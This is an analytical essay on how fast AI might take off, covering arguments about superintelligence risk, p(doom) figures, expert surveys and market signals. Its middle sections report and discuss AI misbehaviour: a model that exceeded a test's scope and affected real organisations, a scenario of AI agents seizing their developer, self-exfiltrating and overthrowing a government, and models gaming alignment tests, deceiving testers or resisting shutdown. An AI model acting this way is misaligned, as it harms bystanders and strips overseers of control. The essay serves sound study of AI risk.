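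The objection is that an event's rarity is weak evidence against it once people can see a specific mechanism that could cause it. For nearly all of those 12,000 years, nobody had a machine that could do research, so those years are a poor guide to a period when such machines exist. By 1939, physicists had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases two or more neutrons, each of which might split another nucleus. After that, the fact that nobody had ever built an atomic bomb was little reason to think that one was impossible.

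The comparison also reveals a weakness in the objection, because physicists could count the neutrons directly. The nearest equivalent for AI is r, the returns to research, and published estimates don't settle whether it is above 1. The mechanism is known but its strength is uncertain, so the low starting probability should still carry some weight. It should carry more weight in forecasts of whether the whole economy will change within a few years than in forecasts of whether AI will automate AI research, because there are now direct measurements of the latter.

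Predicting AI capabilities by what sounds crazy has also worked badly in recent years. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Coding agents have improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. These surprises are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't be able to do something. But they came from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the work, so they are much weaker evidence about how fast drug trials or courts will change.

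### Doubts about current methods

Williams, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that today's methods may eventually produce AI as capable as human experts, but other sceptics deny it. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. He thinks that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. His reason is that they don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company building "world models" meant to learn how the physical world works, as a child does (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

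LeCun supports this with a calculation, which Yang (2026) describes in a Chinese news report. Large language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received 115 terabytes through the optic nerve, which carries about two megabytes a second. LeCun treats the two amounts as roughly equal and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

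The comparison counts raw data, most of which is repetitive because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next. Children born blind also develop ordinary human intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. And companies now supplement existing text with reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics and programming.

LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. According to Park (2026), a reporter for the South Korean site iNews24, he said in October that in other fields AI merely replays the knowledge humanity has built up. The exception is large because AI research consists mostly of software and mathematics. Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, companies could still automate much of their research.

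Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that superintelligence, if it is possible, is many key innovations away and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations. Newport dismisses this as a version of Good's idea, which futurists have been repeating since the 1960s. But the idea's age doesn't count against it, and METR has now found that AI is probably speeding up research at one leading company. Still, AI might get much better at routine research without finding the missing innovations.

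Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates the proof's significance, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. Marcus also emphasises that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge agrees that he guided the approach, but adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

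The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only recombine what people have already written. They don't settle the narrower claim that AI needs new methods to master the physical world, or fields where success is hard to check. This narrower claim is similar to the doubt about getting from an SAR to TED-AI. It implies a delay after AI takes over AI research, but gives little reason to doubt that AI will take over that research.

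### What both sides accept

Williams thinks none of the arguments for slower change is decisive. He says they show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale. He therefore thinks sceptics have to accept that believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously. Measuring progress towards it is one of their four research directions, partly to get early warning of its effects.

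Many believers, too, accept that the timing is uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to say superintelligence has no meaningful chance of arriving in 2027, but he wants plans that would work if the crucial events came that year and would not fail if they came later.

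## Why a fast transition is expected to be dangerous

A fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily end badly. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases, and the young Yudkowsky hoped for something like this. Fear of the singularity comes from a further argument about what a superintelligence would try to do and whether anyone could stop it.

### From superintelligence to catastrophe

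The argument assumes that a superintelligence would pursue goals, which Bensinger and colleagues think very likely. It then needs four premises.

1. Capability does not guarantee good goals.
2. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. People could not stop a superintelligence that had the wrong goals.

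In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Few critics dispute the thesis, but it only concerns which minds are possible. People might still manage to build a superintelligence with good goals.

The idea that very different goals lead to similar behaviour goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess can both do more with extra computers, and neither can succeed after being switched off. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an AI choose among 99 others. If its goal ranks all 100 outcomes at random, there is a 99% chance that the top-ranked one requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in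 2021. However, training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers can reward a model for accepting shutdown. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained systems.

Much therefore depends on which goals an AI learns in training. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still handled the jumps and obstacles well, but it had learned to pursue something other than the coin.

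Today's best models also behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

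The claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence is the hardest to test. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, summarises a scenario from Paul Christiano in which a group of AI agents takes control of the company that built them and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then seize internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things.

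### What speed adds

All four premises could hold in a slow takeoff too, but people would have more time to find failures in weaker systems and fix them. The UK institute published its account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's detailed assessment followed on 23 October, more than eleven weeks later. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it is today, those weeks would bring more than two years of progress at the present rate. By the time Anthropic finished studying Mythos 5, its staff might already be using far more capable models.

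A fast takeoff would also leave companies relying on AI for much of the safety work. Häggström thinks the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is to hope that increasingly capable systems will solve the alignment problem for them. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that better grading of models' work should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

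Combining several approaches might work better. If two approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked. But both could easily fail for the same reason, such as a model behaving well only when it recognises a test. Using AI to find better approaches has a similar problem, because a company would have to trust a system's research before it knew whether the system was trustworthy. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the existing alignment tests.

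Competition makes it harder to stop and check. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. He admits few people share this view.

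Companies also worry about falling behind if they slow down alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Restraint is still possible under competition. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

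### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human will die. They don't predict when. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the way companies make AI. Engineers understand the training process, but they don't write the billions of numbers it produces and can't tell what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody watching our ancestors eat fruit could have predicted that. An AI's preferences might likewise match its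 developers' intentions until the AI had the power to satisfy those preferences in new ways. It could then kill people without hating them, because it had a use for the land and energy that keep them alive.

They also argue that nobody would get a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a safety method that worked on an AI too weak to take over would have to work the first time it was used on an AI that could take over.

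The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can test an AI, partly inspect it and retrain it before release, and evolution had no such steps. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could deceive the people testing it. The argument that there is only one try depends heavily on speed. Failures in one model are a useful warning about the next if each is only slightly more capable than the last, but they may give no warning if a company goes from a harmless model to an unstoppable one within weeks.

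The book's near-certainty is hard to justify. Someone who is 95% sure of the conclusion because of the four premises must be, on average, almost 99% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. There is good evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence that every future method will fail.

### Christiano, Shlegeris and Hubinger

Christiano's warning attracted attention partly because he had long been one of the more optimistic safety researchers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and gave his estimates to Patel in November, speaking as a private citizen.

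Two other safety researchers, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, also gave figures in 2026. The blogger Alex Wennerberg quotes their figures in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | "More like" 10% than 1% |
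| Christiano | The same, if developers go full speed ahead | One year | Significantly more than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI prevents normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | One year | Maybe 20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) gives a similar summary: a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

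Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would have a well over 30% chance of taking over within the year. So he is much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky, though he thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon.

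### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Shlegeris and Hubinger could agree about the chance of extinction, even though Shlegeris's figure is much higher. His 20% a year would add up to 89% over ten years if it held steady, while Hubinger's 10% over a decade works out at about 1% a year. But Shlegeris's figure includes a major war that disrupts ordinary life and leaves most people alive, whereas Hubinger's covers only the death of every human. Shlegeris may also think that the risk is concentrated in the next few years.

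Even one person's estimates can differ when they cover different outcomes or time periods. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. They also quote an April 2024 statement in which he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The larger figure has no deadline, and an existential threat can include a permanent loss of control that people survive. Hinton has also explained that he often gives a lower number than his own estimate because other experts are less worried.

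Asked for his p(doom) on a Redwood Research podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said it depended on the definition and gave misaligned AI takeover as one option. Extinction might follow a takeover years later, or never. Mowshowitz adds another threshold, the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter in practice. It might pass before anyone notices a takeover. The numbers are also much less precise than they look. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

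### Reasons to expect better

Alignment might improve along with capability, which is one reason for hope. Early discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that did terrible harm by following an instruction literally. That kind of accident looks less likely because better language models are usually better at working out what people mean. But just as a con artist can understand a victim, an AI can understand what people want without sharing their goals.

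In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs generally seem "pretty nice". It surely matters for the next few models, which will probably resemble today's, but it is weaker evidence about systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people, especially if other AIs design them with new methods.

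Several AI systems might also check one another. Companies already use models to monitor other models, and so far researchers have seen little sign of collusion. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of those actions get past both. But copies of the same model may miss the same actions. If every copy misses the same 5%, at least 5% of dangerous actions will get through no matter how many copies are added.

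The misbehaviour that researchers have observed may not be a good guide to the future either. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's explanation also describes a model that pursued its assigned task too aggressively, which is a fair reason not to treat the incident as a small takeover attempt. But a system that ignores limits to complete a narrow task is much like what Omohundro described, and it would be more dangerous if it were more capable.

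METR's October 2026 review is the best outside evidence on how safe current models are and why. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because alignment training or safeguards were working well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

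The review supports the sceptics' view of current models, but not the hope that companies are already solving alignment. If models are safe because they can't do much harm, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless something else makes them safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". METR did not rule out misalignment, but this does not mean it found any, and its conclusion is compatible with the next generation of models being well aligned.

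### People who welcome an early singularity

Some people expect the same rapid change and look forward to it. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected great gains in science and living standards, and thought people would adapt as they did to earlier technologies. He still wanted developers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Effective accelerationists, whose online movement began in 2022, go further and want to speed up AI development.

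People who believe the singularity is near hold different views about its risks. Clark, of Anthropic, thinks it has already begun, but he defines it as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Amodei takes the risks seriously but has also described enormous benefits, including perhaps a century of progress in biology within a decade. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticises people who discuss AI risk in a quasi-religious way and demand extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

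The optimists' best argument is that people will die during any delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Someone who cared only about people alive today should want to wait a year if waiting reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If they put the risk at 10%, a year of safety work that removed a tenth of it would be more than enough to justify the wait. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk entirely.

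## What surveys and markets say about timing

Most experts who answer surveys expect human-level AI much later than the AI Futures Project does, typically in the 2040s or 2050s. Their dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, however. Long-term interest rates also give little sign that investors expect human-level AI soon.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported 170 responses to a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040. That date depends heavily on who replied. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 responses, and their median was 2040. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers answered,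 and their median was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence within two years, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%.

In 2016, the research project AI Impacts began a longer series of surveys of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The series used a stricter definition, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives as machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate group ran a similar survey in late 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

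| Survey | Responses | What the AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | – | Every task, or almost every task, that humans can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 740 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Some of the change could reflect who answered, since AI Impacts recruited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Few of the same people answered the two earlier surveys either, as only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, according to Asterisk's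 *Through a Glass Darkly*.

AI Impacts also asked when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen no later than the automation of every task. Yet in 2023 the researchers' combined forecast for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for the automation of every task. The gap had been wider in 2022, when the forecast for full automation was 2164.

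*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as a milestone that also requires economic deployment. That would explain a delay, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture the whole job of a surgeon or plumber, while "task" makes them picture something small and well defined. Whatever the reason, quoting 2116 as the view of AI researchers is about as justified as quoting 2047.

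The answers about AI research are just as hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the researchers collectively gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task by the early 2030s. But their median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. Doing every task includes doing that job, so many of them had probably not thought the question through.

The combined dates also depend on the statistical methods used. Each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to merge the curves. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, the median date was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents gave extremely distant years.

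In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. That survey is therefore weak evidence of what researchers think after the past three years of progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent evidence from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025 and regularly puts new questions to the same people. The panel began with about 340 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

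The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a round of questions from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most LEAP members would agree that such a system existed.

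The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s rather than 2050. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

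These dates are much later than those of people who work on AI risk. In the February 2026 survey on existential risk, the median date was 2033, even though that survey's definition of AGI also required it to do physical jobs. But LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project are forecasting different things. LEAP would not count a Superhuman AI Researcher as AGI if a company kept it for its own use, however good it was, or if it could only do AI research.

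| LEAP question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Median year for AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The last two rows use a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A technology of the century, such as electricity, is at level 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. Expectations rose over the nine months, most among superforecasters, but 74% of participants finished within a point of where they started. A singularity by 2040 would belong at level 10, or perhaps 9. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11% and level 9 an average of 24%, so most of them did not consider a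 singularity the most likely outcome, but they did not dismiss it as absurd.

Although the panel expected AGI late, its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

An earlier round, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a benchmark of hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five while earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still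 far too slow, but the error was smaller than the percentages make it look.

The experts in that round also expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise about 40% by 2030, from $14.2 million to $20 million. Replacing most of a company's researchers with AI would probably raise it much more, so few of the experts can have expected that to happen by then.

All these answers date from before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and LEAP's experts may have moved their dates earlier since.

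### The misworded question

One widely quoted LEAP figure was wrong. In its first report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the institute had asked the panel to predict what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress.

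Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

For someone who thinks rapid progress has only a 1% chance, the same calculation gives about 11%. The question could therefore make very sceptical experts look much less sceptical. Some respondents probably gave their own probability anyway, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. Nobody can tell how many respondents answered this way, so the 23% is a poor guide to what experts believe.

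The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the format on the grounds that it can score predictions about the panel's votes even if people in 2030 disagree about how rapid progress has been. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal did not think it invalidated the others.

### Company staff, academics, economists and superforecasters

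In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Half of the AI specialists gave it between 5% and 20%.

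The groups differed more about what would follow. If AI progress were rapid, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. Believers have much faster growth in mind. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, whereas in Christiano's "slow" takeoff world output doubles in four, which takes growth of about 19% a year. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. Views also varied more within each group than between groups.

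LEAP's early rounds had the same pattern. Only 32 of 408 comparisons among the institute's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often thought this would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement, but one academic feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising it.

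The results are compatible because "industry" includes very different people. Only 20 of LEAP's original industry members worked at any of five leading companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, so any short timelines among them would barely change the group's average. The interviews are also weak evidence, since only seven of the 25 people interviewed worked at a leading AI company at the time, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

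### Why experts disagree

Some of the gap comes from people's choices about where to work. Researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for AI companies, and the conference-goers Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave earlier dates than the most-cited researchers did. Selection can explain why a company is full of people with short timelines, but that doesn't mean they are wrong, because people who correctly saw AI coming would also have been more likely to join.

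Company staff also see systems before anyone else. One described watching arguments against rapid progress fail every couple of years. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, which suggests that this access matters. But the four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views about how clear the path was.

AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors to expect great things, and academics have one because sounding credulous could damage their reputations. Neither incentive explains why Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, still has much shorter timelines than most experts.

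Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, especially when one forecast is about a superhuman researcher and another is about an AI that can do every job. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition and had the same information. Karger and colleagues' results support this conclusion, because their respondents all read the same scenarios and still gave very different answers. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for the chance of slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%.

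People can also disagree about what test scores mean even when they agree on the scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, whose timelines are decades long, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about the danger of AI. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off and the other seeing future AI as an agent that might develop its own drives and resist control. The experts also disagreed about timing. Of those surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it.

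Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of the experts were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's idea that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. Those who knew the idea were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

The data offer only weak support for this explanation. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Field gave his respondents short texts, some of which argued that AI was dangerous, and found no clear change in their views. The texts took only a few minutes to read, which makes this a mild test, but a simple lack of information should have been fairly easy to correct. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single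 fellowship.

### The interest-rate test

Unlike surveys, markets show what people do with their money. In a 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer willing lenders, so borrowers must offer more. A standard formula for the real rate is

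r = ρ + θg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 11% gives 12%.

Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They took this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used real interest rates to argue that investors thought the technology improbable.

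How much rates should rise depends on how confident investors are. The table extends the formula to a 30-year loan, using the same values for ρ and θ.

| What investors expect | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth will certainly jump from 2% to 11% in ten years | 6.0 points |
| A 50% chance of that jump | 1.8 points |
| A 20% chance of that jump | 0.6 points |
| A 25% chance of extinction within 30 years | 1.0 point |

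The rise in rates shrinks faster than the probability because a loan is most valuable to the lender in futures where growth stays slow, so those futures largely determine its price. The test therefore detects near-certainty well but serious worry poorly. If every investor were as worried as the median respondent to the February 2026 risk survey, and thought extinction would come within 30 years if it came at all, long-term rates would rise by only about one percentage point.

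The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to 2.5% in 2025. But heavy government borrowing could easily produce a rise of that size, so the rise is weak evidence that investors had begun to expect a singularity.

Later work casts doubt on the formula. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen if people fear that AI will take their wages while its owners collect the gains, because they would then want more safe savings even in a booming economy. An earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), suggests that competition for wealth before AI arrives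 could push rates up. Because plausible models predict opposite effects on rates, a low rate is weak evidence about what investors believe.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth produces. If people had more of the same goods, an extra dollar would be worth less to them in future. But if AI created something new that they badly wanted, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years, they would have a strong reason to save for it.

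Market prices may also be a poor guide to AI timing. Pension funds and central banks buy long-term government bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. An investor who thinks bond prices don't reflect the prospect of advanced AI can bet that they will fall, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. If AI kills everyone before that happens, the investor will earn nothing from the bet despite having been right about AI.

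## How earlier predictions turned out

Most experts disagree with the AI Futures Project about timing, and one way to decide whom to believe is to check whose earlier predictions were right. An old prediction is a fair test if the forecaster made it in advance, gave a date and was precise enough that a stranger could check it. Few predictions about AI meet all three conditions, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Selection is also a problem, because people who look up old predictions usually know how they turned out and often have a point to make.

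### Yudkowsky's early dates

Among believers, Yudkowsky made the most clearly wrong predictions. Ben Garfinkel collected several of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it, and hoped that superintelligence would come first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

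Some of Yudkowsky's predicted dates were partly goals. He once wrote that he had a "target date" of 2005 for the singularity, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it with $100 million a year. That may excuse his AI predictions a little, but not his nanotechnology predictions, because he expected other people to build nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's defenders usually point out that he has disowned his early predictions. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He was about 20 in 1999. Garfinkel replies that the old belief looks a lot like the current one, since both involve unusual confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone. A disowned prediction still counts as a miss, but it is weaker evidence about his present views, which he holds for different reasons.

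Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a fuller review would surely look better. But one of them dates from after the disavowal. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding some deep insight and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. Progress since then has required enormous computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Yudkowsky gave no date, however, so strictly speaking the prediction is still open.

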